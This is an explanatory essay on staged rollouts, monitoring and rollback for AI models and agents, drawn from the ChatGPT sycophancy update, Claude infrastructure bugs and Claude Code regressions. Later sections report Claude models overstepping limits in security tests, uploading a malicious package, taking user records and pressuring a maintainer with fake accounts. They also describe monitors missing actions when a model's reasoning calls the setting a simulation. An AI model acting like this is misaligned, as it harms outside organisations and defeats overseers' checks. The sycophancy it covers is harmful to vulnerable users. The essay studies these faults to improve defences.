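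OpenAI's human testers did better. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI acknowledges the testers' unease but maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the newspaper's version is right, OpenAI had found the fault before release and only had to act on it. In both versions, the company gave favourable numbers more weight than its experts' doubts.

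OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Over the weekend it monitored the results while users complained. One of them jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe" to ChatGPT, which replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began to reverse the update late on Sunday 27 April and finished around Tuesday, taking care to keep the service stable.

Surprisingly, the public disliked a model that test users had preferred. One possible reason is that the people who complained loudest were not typical. Another, suggested by OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is that the company relied too much on short-term feedback. A single compliment may be pleasant, but someone who gets one with every answer may start to distrust them all. An A/B test that compares individual answers would not detect this distrust.

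Some users never tired of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH cannot explain most of these cases, since it was in use for only about five days. But the reporters describe people who returned daily and talked for hours, and a test that rewards daily use would treat that as a sign of satisfaction.

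The rollback also went back only as far as GG, a version from late March, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If the A/B test also compared HH with GG, as seems likely, it could show only how much HH had changed since March. A fault that grows a little with each update may never look large in such a comparison.

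### Faults in Claude's servers

A model's answers can get worse even if its weights stay the same. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's technical report on three independent faults.

A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The error involved the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Separately, a wrong setting on some TPU servers corrupted the output of Sonnet 4 and two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Users saw odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

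The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A model writes one token at a time, and the server often chooses each token from a short list of the most probable ones. The bug disrupted a fast method of making that list, so the server chose poor tokens more often than it should have. The bug mainly affected Haiku 3.5, a small model.

The routing error began on 5 August. Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), says it affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when the share began to grow. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic had fixed the error by 4 September.

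So for 24 days the fault reached only a small group of requests, much like an update in a canary release. The group was probably large enough to reveal the fault, and 24 days is far longer than most bake times. But Anthropic did not know this group was different, so it had no reason to compare it with other requests.

A company that tracks only the overall share of bad answers can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose that 1% of requests go to the wrong servers, and that the share of bad answers there rises from 5% to 25%. The overall share rises only from 5% to 5.2%. By the usual formula for A/B tests, the company would need about 194,000 ratings from before the change and as many from after it to detect that difference. If it compared the affected servers with the others, it would need only about 50 ratings from each group.

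Anthropic could have made such comparisons without waiting for ratings. It has strict standards for keeping each model equivalent on all three kinds of chip, and it could have checked this by regularly sending the same prompts to every type of server and comparing the next-token probabilities. Customers can already detect unannounced model changes in much the same way. Small differences between chips are normal, but a large one would show engineers which type of server to check.

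The compiler bug suited an even simpler test, because a list of the most probable tokens is either right or wrong. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that Anthropic's published test for this bug only printed the results for someone to read. An automatic test that compared the results with a known correct answer could have blocked the release.

User complaints were hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) says that developers began reporting in late August that Claude had become much worse at coding. Some suspected Anthropic of secretly saving money, while others blamed long conversations or the users' own growing projects. People had made similar complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 and about Claude in August 2024, and many observers had attributed those to rising expectations. A company therefore has some reason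 to doubt complaints that its model has become "dumber", even when the users are right.

Different users also had different problems, and some faults had ended before others were at their worst. The fault in Opus 4 and 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). On 9 September Anthropic reported two faults as resolved. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models and said it had found the causes of all the reported problems. It closed the incident on 17 September.

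### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a harness that lets a Claude model read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. On 23 April 2026, after weeks of complaints, Anthropic explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three separate changes had made the product worse. The model weights had not changed, and customers who used Claude directly through the API were not affected.

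On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, the program sometimes seemed to freeze. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April.

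This was a mistake of judgement rather than a bug. The tests had correctly predicted that quality would drop, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind.

The second change, on 26 March, affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later steps. Anthropic also caches recent text so that the next request needs less processing, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after an hour, the servers had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to reduce that processing by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

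Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less information about why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also made the cache less useful, which probably explains why some customers used up their allowance unexpectedly fast.

The bug had passed several reviews by people and by software, two kinds of automated test, and a trial by Anthropic's employees. The reviewers and tests missed it partly because it appeared only after an hour of inactivity. CrowdStrike's tests had similarly missed a fault because they never used a specific pattern in the 21st field. An unrelated display change also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers failed to reproduce it even on the public version. They took more than a week to find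 the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Anthropic later rechecked the faulty change with its Code Review tool. The tool found the bug when it used the Opus 4.7 model and had all the relevant code, but it missed the bug with the older Opus 4.6.

The last change added two sentences to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task required more, at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm, and Anthropic released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. During its investigation, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

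The timing made this fault harder to recognise, because users who noticed a difference could easily blame the new model. But Anthropic had also given the new prompt to people who still used Opus 4.6. If it had held the prompt back from half of them, comparing the two halves would have isolated the prompt's effect.

Only two of the three changes, the lower effort and the caching bug, were ever active together, from 26 March to 7 April, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes all three as overlapping. Between 10 and 16 April, none was active. Someone who compared experiences with a colleague might therefore have heard about a different fault, or about none.

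One customer, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, found a better way to measure the decline. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and saw that the agent had become more likely to start editing before it had read the relevant files. Measuring what an agent does is useful because the result doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased with the answer. Anthropic's report does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported fit the faults it describes.

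LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for degrading Claude Code silently and waiting until seven weeks after the first change to explain. The delay left programmers wondering whether their own code or prompts were at fault. But "silently" is too strong a word for the reduction in reasoning effort, which Anthropic had explained in a message inside the program.

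### What failed in each case

The faults lasted between 4 and 34 days:

| Fault | Period | Days | What mainly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in ChatGPT | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 | The signal, because the fault raised users' approval |
| Claude routing error | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 | The comparison group, because bad answers were mixed with good ones |
| Corrupted Claude output | 25 August–2 September 2025 | 8 | The comparison group |
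| Claude compiler bug | Late August–early September 2025 | 10 to 14 | The comparison group, and the lack of a simple test |
| Lower effort in Claude Code | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 | Anthropic's judgement of a loss it had measured |
| Caching bug in Claude Code | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 | The stage, because employees' trials did not match customers' use |
| Length limits in Claude Code | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 | The stage, because a wide release followed narrow tests |

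Anthropic's report does not describe a gradual release for any of the Claude Code changes. Anthropic promised to introduce gradual rollouts, which suggests that it had not used them consistently.

The companies spent most of this time finding the faults. OpenAI's rollback took a day once the company decided on it, and withdrawing a prompt can be even quicker. CrowdStrike, by contrast, replaced Channel File 291 within 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to repair their machines. Fast rollback is an advantage of hosted AI, but Anthropic could not use it to fix the routing error until it knew the error existed.

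An ordinary staged release did not prevent OpenAI's faulty update, because its canary stage produced misleading results. Staging would more likely have helped with Claude Code. If Anthropic had first lowered the effort setting for 5% of users, the other 95% would have kept the better setting while Anthropic studied the results.

But a smaller release also produces fewer complaints. If 5% of users had been on the new setting, Anthropic might have received about a twentieth as many complaints, and it already found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A company that relies on complaints may therefore take longer to find faults in a staged release. It has to record which version each complaint is about so that it can compare the complaint rate in the test group with the rate among everyone else.

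### Faults that staged release caught

There is little public evidence of staged rollouts catching faults early. The clearest sign comes from Anthropic's installation instructions for Claude Code, which describe a stable channel that is usually about a week behind the latest version and "skips releases with major regressions". Anthropic can skip a faulty release only if someone finds the fault first, so early users of the latest version presumably protect those on the stable channel at least sometimes. The instructions do not name any skipped release.

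A week's delay could have spared customers the length limits, because Anthropic withdrew them after four days. The same delay would probably not have stopped the caching bug, which took 15 days to fix, unless Anthropic had already judged the complaints serious enough to hold those releases back.

Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) later announced that organisations could require an approved range of Claude Code versions. A company can now try a new version with a few programmers before allowing it for the rest. This cannot protect the company from faults on Anthropic's servers, such as those of 2025, because those faults do not depend on the version installed.

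Companies have little reason to publicize the faults they catch in a canary release, because few users have noticed them and an announcement would mostly draw attention to a mistake. Nearly all the known cases are therefore failures, and nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of faults staged release catches.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published just over three months after the rollback, reports scores on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of the new model, which it had not done in the April A/B test, and found it was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

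These results may somewhat overstate the improvement. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and the system card does not specify whether the same scoring method produced the test results. If it did, the training may have improved the score more than the behaviour. Outside tests suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

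OpenAI had also promised to explain smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on 3 October, and includes new tests for problems such as emotional reliance. For a later model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking* estimates how often answers would break the company's content rules in real use, with harassment violations at about 47 in every 100,000 outputs. OpenAI can make such estimates before release, but it bases them on conversations with an earlier model, and people may talk differently to a new one.

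OpenAI's promise to block a launch over bad behaviour, even if users like the model, is the hardest to check. There appears to be no public example of it doing so. The commercial pressure has not gone away, since an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

After the 2025 server faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating user reports. InfoQ's summary does not mention gradual release of infrastructure changes. Less than six months later, Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce what users were reporting. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code rather than in the servers, so this does not prove that the company broke its promises, but its tests still missed problems that were obvious to some customers.

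In April 2026 Anthropic promised soak periods, its term for bake time, and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. It also promised to have more employees use the same version as customers, and to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It does not appear to have said publicly whether it has done these things.

After Anthropic withdrew the length limits, a Reddit user claimed that the instructions were still in the system prompt, and InfoQ treated this as confirmed. But the user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which is not in the text Anthropic had published, so the user may have found a different instruction. Anthropic could settle such questions by publishing each version of the prompt with its dates.

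There is more evidence that Anthropic has changed how it reviews code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code by October 2026, and one proposed change had gone through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team acknowledged that it still lacked one of the controls it wanted. More thorough review should catch some bugs earlier, but the caching bug had passed several reviews, and no code review would have flagged the lower reasoning effort because it was a deliberate choice.

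## Where staged release fails for AI agents, and what would make it work

A canary release works when a fault is visible, appears soon, affects the small group that gets the update first as it would affect everyone, and does limited harm that someone can undo. The crashes of July 2024 met most of these conditions, but an AI agent's mistakes may meet none of them. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, before a canary release could have begun. Staged release is still useful for agents, because a large provider handles enough work to notice common faults within hours. Rare and irreversible faults need other precautions, and good evidence supports only some of those.

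### When a canary is informative

Suppose that an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests, and that an update makes the agent too trusting. The fault would differ from Channel File 291 on every condition:

| Condition | Channel File 291 | A refund agent that accepts false claims |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is visible | The machine crashes and stops reporting | The refund looks like any other |
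| It appears soon | Within minutes on a busy machine | Perhaps at the next audit |
| It affects the small group as it would everyone | Yes, on Windows machines with a recent sensor | Not until dishonest customers discover it |
| The harm is limited and reversible | Each copy of the file crashes one machine, which staff can repair | The money may be gone |

Results from a small group of customers will understate the risk of fraud. If the new agent pays anyone who uses a certain phrase, few people will find the phrase while only 1% of customers deal with that version. Once all customers deal with it, the phrase will spread.

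A small canary release also limits harm less for AI agents than for Windows machines, because a single agent with access to the shop's payment system could empty an account in one task.

Some 2026 models often suspect that they are being tested, so their behavior in a monitored stage may not predict their later behavior. However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

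### How many tasks it takes to find a rare fault

Suppose that an agent takes a harmful action, such as deleting the wrong file, in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, and that an update raises this to 2. The provider has to compare two rates, as in an A/B test of thumbs-down ratings. When both rates are this low, it needs about this many tasks from each version:

*n* ≈ 7.84(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ is the new one. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rate has not changed, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ (the test's power). With *p*₁ = 0.00001 and *p*₂ = 0.00002, *n* is about 2.35 million.

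The table shows what happens when the rate doubles from other starting points. It assumes a large provider whose canary handles 500,000 tasks a day.

| Harmful actions per 100,000 tasks | Tasks needed from each version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 2,000 | 2,350 | 7 minutes |
| From 100 to 200 | 23,500 | About 1 hour |
| From 10 to 20 | 235,000 | 11 hours |
| From 1 to 2 | 2.35 million | 5 days |
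| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 23.5 million | 47 days |

Larger rises take fewer tasks to detect. A rise from 1 to 10 per 100,000 would take about 106,000 tasks, while a rise from 1 to 1.5 would take 7.8 million. A company whose agent handles 200 insurance claims a day would need 32 years to detect the doubling from 1 to 2.

The provider can save some time by comparing the canary with everyone still on the old version, rather than with a group of equal size. If the canary is 5% of users, it then needs about 1.6 million tasks instead of 2.35 million.

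In every row of the table, the new version takes about 47 harmful actions before the comparison is complete, roughly 24 more than the old version would have taken. That may be acceptable if the harmful action is sending a rude email, but the provider can't wait for a statistically reliable result if it is deleting a customer's database.

### Mistakes in judging the outcome

These figures assume that the provider knows which tasks went wrong. In practice it usually relies on a grader, often another AI model, which misses some harmful actions and raises false alarms about harmless ones. If the grader catches a share *s* of harmful actions and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the number of tasks becomes approximately

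*n* ≈ 7.84[*s*(*p*₁ + *p*₂) + 2*f*] / [*s*²(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²]

For the same rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000, the results are:

| Grader | Tasks needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2.35 million |
| Catches 95%, no false alarms | 2.5 million |
| Catches 95%, false alarm in 1 of 100,000 tasks | 4.2 million |
| Catches 95%, false alarm in 1 of 10,000 tasks | 20 million |
| Catches 95%, false alarm in 1 of 1,000 tasks | 176 million |

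Răduță and colleagues warn that a judge catching 95% of bad answers still passes one in twenty. That is a serious weakness in a filter that has to block every bad answer, but it hardly affects a comparison between two versions. False alarms damage that comparison far more because they can vastly outnumber the real faults.

The remedy is for people to read the flagged tasks and discard the false alarms, which would bring the trial back to a manageable size. This would take fairly little work, because with one false alarm in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 2.5 million tasks for each of the two versions would produce about 5,000 flagged tasks in all.

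A grader that judges the two versions differently is harder to correct. Răduță and colleagues point out that an AI judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges. Suppose the true rate of harmful actions doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000, but the grader catches 95% of the old version's harmful actions and only 45% of the new version's, because the new version explains itself more persuasively. The measured rate then falls from 0.95 to 0.90 per 100,000, and more data would only make the provider surer that the update was an improvement.

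### Harm that takes weeks to appear

An agent may write a program with a security flaw that nobody finds for months, or approve an insurance claim that an auditor rejects at the end of the quarter. If only a tenth of harmful actions are discovered during the bake time, a rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 tasks looks like a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the provider needs 23.5 million tasks from each version to detect it.

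*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) handles delayed outcomes in ordinary prediction models by using two time windows. Measures that depend on the true outcome use only cases old enough for the outcome to have arrived, while checks on incoming data run up to the present. An agent's provider could likewise count failed commands and refused permissions immediately, but compare refunds only after the dispute period has ended.

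To detect slow faults, the provider has to keep some users on the old version until the slowest outcomes appear, even after updating everyone else. Otherwise it has nothing to compare the late results with. This won't protect most users from a slow fault, but it can reveal the fault and show which update caused it.

### Faults that need many agents

Some faults appear only when agents deal with one another. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent might sometimes get stuck in an endless negotiation when both run the new version. If 1% of agents have the new version and meet others at random, only 1% of a new agent's dealings are with another new one. A fault that would spoil 1 in 1,000 dealings after full release would spoil only 1 in 100,000 of the new agents' dealings during the canary.

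Other faults become serious only when many agents run at once. One agent that retries a failed booking every second is a nuisance to an airline, but a million of them could bring down its website.

A provider can make such faults visible by giving the new version to every agent in one company or marketplace, so that the updated agents interact with each other. The trial must then be larger, because tasks within one company tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than unrelated tasks. Statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each company and *r* is the correlation between them. With 10,000 tasks per company and a correlation of only 0.001, the factor is 11, so detecting the rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 would take about 26 million tasks. This approach is therefore better at finding large, obvious failures than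 at measuring small changes in a rate.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A rollback restores the old model, but it cannot unsend an email, recover money from a thief or bring back a deleted record that had no backup. For such actions, a canary release reveals a fault only after it has done real damage.

Even a trial with no irreversible mistakes gives limited assurance. By the rule of three, a provider would need about 3 million tasks without such a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. An agent that handles 10 million tasks a month could still make up to ten of them a month.

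### Harm before the first ring

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises of the kind Anthropic runs before a release, in which the model must find text hidden on a target computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, had left the connection open. As is normal in these exercises, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

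Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, but stopped once it had written in its reasoning that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

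The four incidents involved seven runs, a tiny group by the standards of a staged release. Those runs still harmed several organisations, because the harm depended on what each agent could reach.

The faults also took time to detect. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved within the permitted area.

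Other organisations had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That month the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people during its own tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Closing an accidental connection would therefore not have prevented this incident.

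Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, and nobody can estimate from seven hacking exercises how often refund agents would behave this way. But the incidents show that a provider should treat testing as a stage of release, with its own isolation, live monitoring and rules for stopping. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets out stages of this kind, from isolated research to closely monitored use inside the company and then use by outside customers.

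### Where AI providers have the advantage

A provider of hosted agents can roll back an update centrally for every customer, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A popular provider also has enough traffic that it could detect within half a day a doubling of harmful actions from 10 to 20 per 100,000 tasks. Most faults that annoy many users are much more common than that.

The provider can also search its logs again when it learns of a new kind of fault. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

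Privacy limits this advantage. When OpenAI studied past ChatGPT conversations to predict how new models would behave, it left out business accounts, API customers, and its coding agent Codex. Those exclusions cover much of the work where an agent can do serious damage, so a provider may need a customer's permission to monitor the most important tasks.

In at least one public case, agents' behaviour in an early ring also led a developer to pause a release. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after incidents when its own staff used it. It turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions rather than judging each action alone. OpenAI found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use. This account comes from the company itself.

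### Replaying old tasks

Replay has the most evidence behind it of the available precautions. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write another. It then counts how often the new answers break OpenAI's rules. No user sees these answers, so the provider can collect its 47 harmful actions without harming anyone.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might have been forecast as 15 or about 7. The replays were also realistic, with GPT-5.2 classing 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

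*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it in 7. But across all 20 behaviours that the team forecast for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. One forecast was 21 times too low, for a behaviour in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search.

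Replay is therefore better for detecting an upcoming change than for estimating a precise rate. That is still valuable because a provider mainly needs to know whether an update makes things worse.

Agents are harder to replay, because a repeated task might send a second email or change a live database. OpenAI avoided this by having another AI model imitate the tools, using 120,000 tasks from its employees' coding agents. When that model had access to the original code and a collection of past tool responses, a program for telling simulated runs from real ones did little better than guessing.

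OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also usually replays only one response, so it could miss a problem that builds up over a long conversation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

A provider can also replay its worst incidents to test its models. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 transcript from the point where the model had settled on its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next step in about 23% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never held back when continuing the research model's transcript. These tests covered one step at a time, with another model's earlier actions already in place, so they are a useful check for a known fault but do not predict how often it will occur. Anthropic describes building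 tests that represent real use as an open research problem.

### Measuring actions rather than approval

The flattering ChatGPT update showed why user ratings cannot be the only measure. An agent's provider can also count what the agent did, such as the files it deleted, the permissions it requested and the refunds that staff later reversed.

Anthropic's incidents provide some evidence for this approach. One of its monitors read both Mythos 5's actions and its written reasoning, and flagged only about 1% of the actions because the reasoning described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the monitor's input, the monitor flagged about 50%.

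But a model's reasoning can also reveal a fault that its actions don't show. The same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model wrote down the harm it had noticed. A provider should therefore run one monitor with access to the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when either raises an alarm.

### Widening authority in steps

*RADE* recommends separating drafting from execution when an action is hard to reverse. An agent handling refunds, for example, may write the explanation to the customer, but a separate check has to approve the payment, so the agent cannot pay a mistaken refund on its own. The provider can then widen the agent's authority gradually, as Utah does with its prescribing AI. The provider might start with read-only access, then allow drafts that a person approves, and later small payments without approval.

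Limiting the amount at stake in each task restores the cap on harm that a small canary no longer provides. If each task can pay out at most $50, a trial of 1,000 tasks cannot lose more than $50,000, however badly the new version behaves.

The software around the agent has to enforce these limits. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions said there was no internet access, but the network allowed it. Clear instructions do help some models. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident without changes, the model went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of attempts. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. But Mythos 5 continued its attack even when Anthropic gave it clearer signs that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

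Automatic checks before each action are promising but uneven. Anthropic tested the check built into Claude Code's auto mode on three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic also built a new live monitor to stop models from leaving their test environments. It caught the behaviour reliably, though Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran this test.

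### One change at a time

A provider that changes the model, the system prompt and the tools on the same day will struggle to tell which change caused a fault, as the Claude Code complaints of 2026 showed.

Testing ten changes one at a time would take 50 days if each needed a five-day canary. A provider can go faster by assigning each change to users at random and independently. With two changes, some users get both, some get one and some get neither, and the provider can estimate each change's effect from all the users at once. It should still test the final combination, since the changes behind the flattering ChatGPT update had each looked beneficial alone. The evidence for this precaution comes from a few failures and ordinary statistics, not from trials on agents.

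### Stop conditions fixed in advance

A provider that decides what counts as failure after seeing the results will be tempted to excuse them. It will also mistake chance variation for real differences. If it tests all the data collected so far every day for ten days, each time at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing 20 independent measures once each at the same level gives a 64% chance. Engineers who see frequent false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

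The provider can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each measure. Keeping the overall risk near 5% across 20 measures takes about 1.9 times as many tasks, or 4.5 million to detect the rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000. For the gravest harms, the provider should pause the release after one confirmed case rather than wait for a statistical test. *RADE* treats these harms as fixed limits that no gain in speed or usefulness can offset.

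There is little direct evidence that preset conditions make AI releases safer, but they do make self-deception harder. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, which is why the forecasts' disappointing comparison with a "no change" baseline is credible.

### A rollback that people have tried

Sadeghian and colleagues tested canaries and automatic rollback on 13 data streams, using prediction models that a system retrained as conditions changed. When retraining used the fewest resources, removing the canary, and with it the rollback, gave better results on 11 streams. The canary probably held back new models that were usually better than the old ones. On a stream with deliberately corrupted data, where rollback should have been most useful, the system did roll back but still did worse than simple retraining.

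This result shows that caution has drawbacks. But the study weighted all wrong predictions equally, while an agent's worst mistake can do thousands of times more harm than a typical one. The result supports keeping canaries short for harmless changes, but it is a poor reason to drop them for an agent that can spend money.

There also needs to be a way to stop tasks an agent has already started. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rollback that applied only to new tasks could have left the faulty version working for another day. The early version of Opus 4.6 had broken its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but a misconfiguration in the harness made the abort command fail. It tried to stop seven more times and went on to break into a third party's machine.

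A provider can find such a defect before release by starting a long task in a test environment and ordering a rollback halfway through. It should then check that the agent stops, that the agent's passwords and access keys no longer work, and that the old version can take over the unfinished task.
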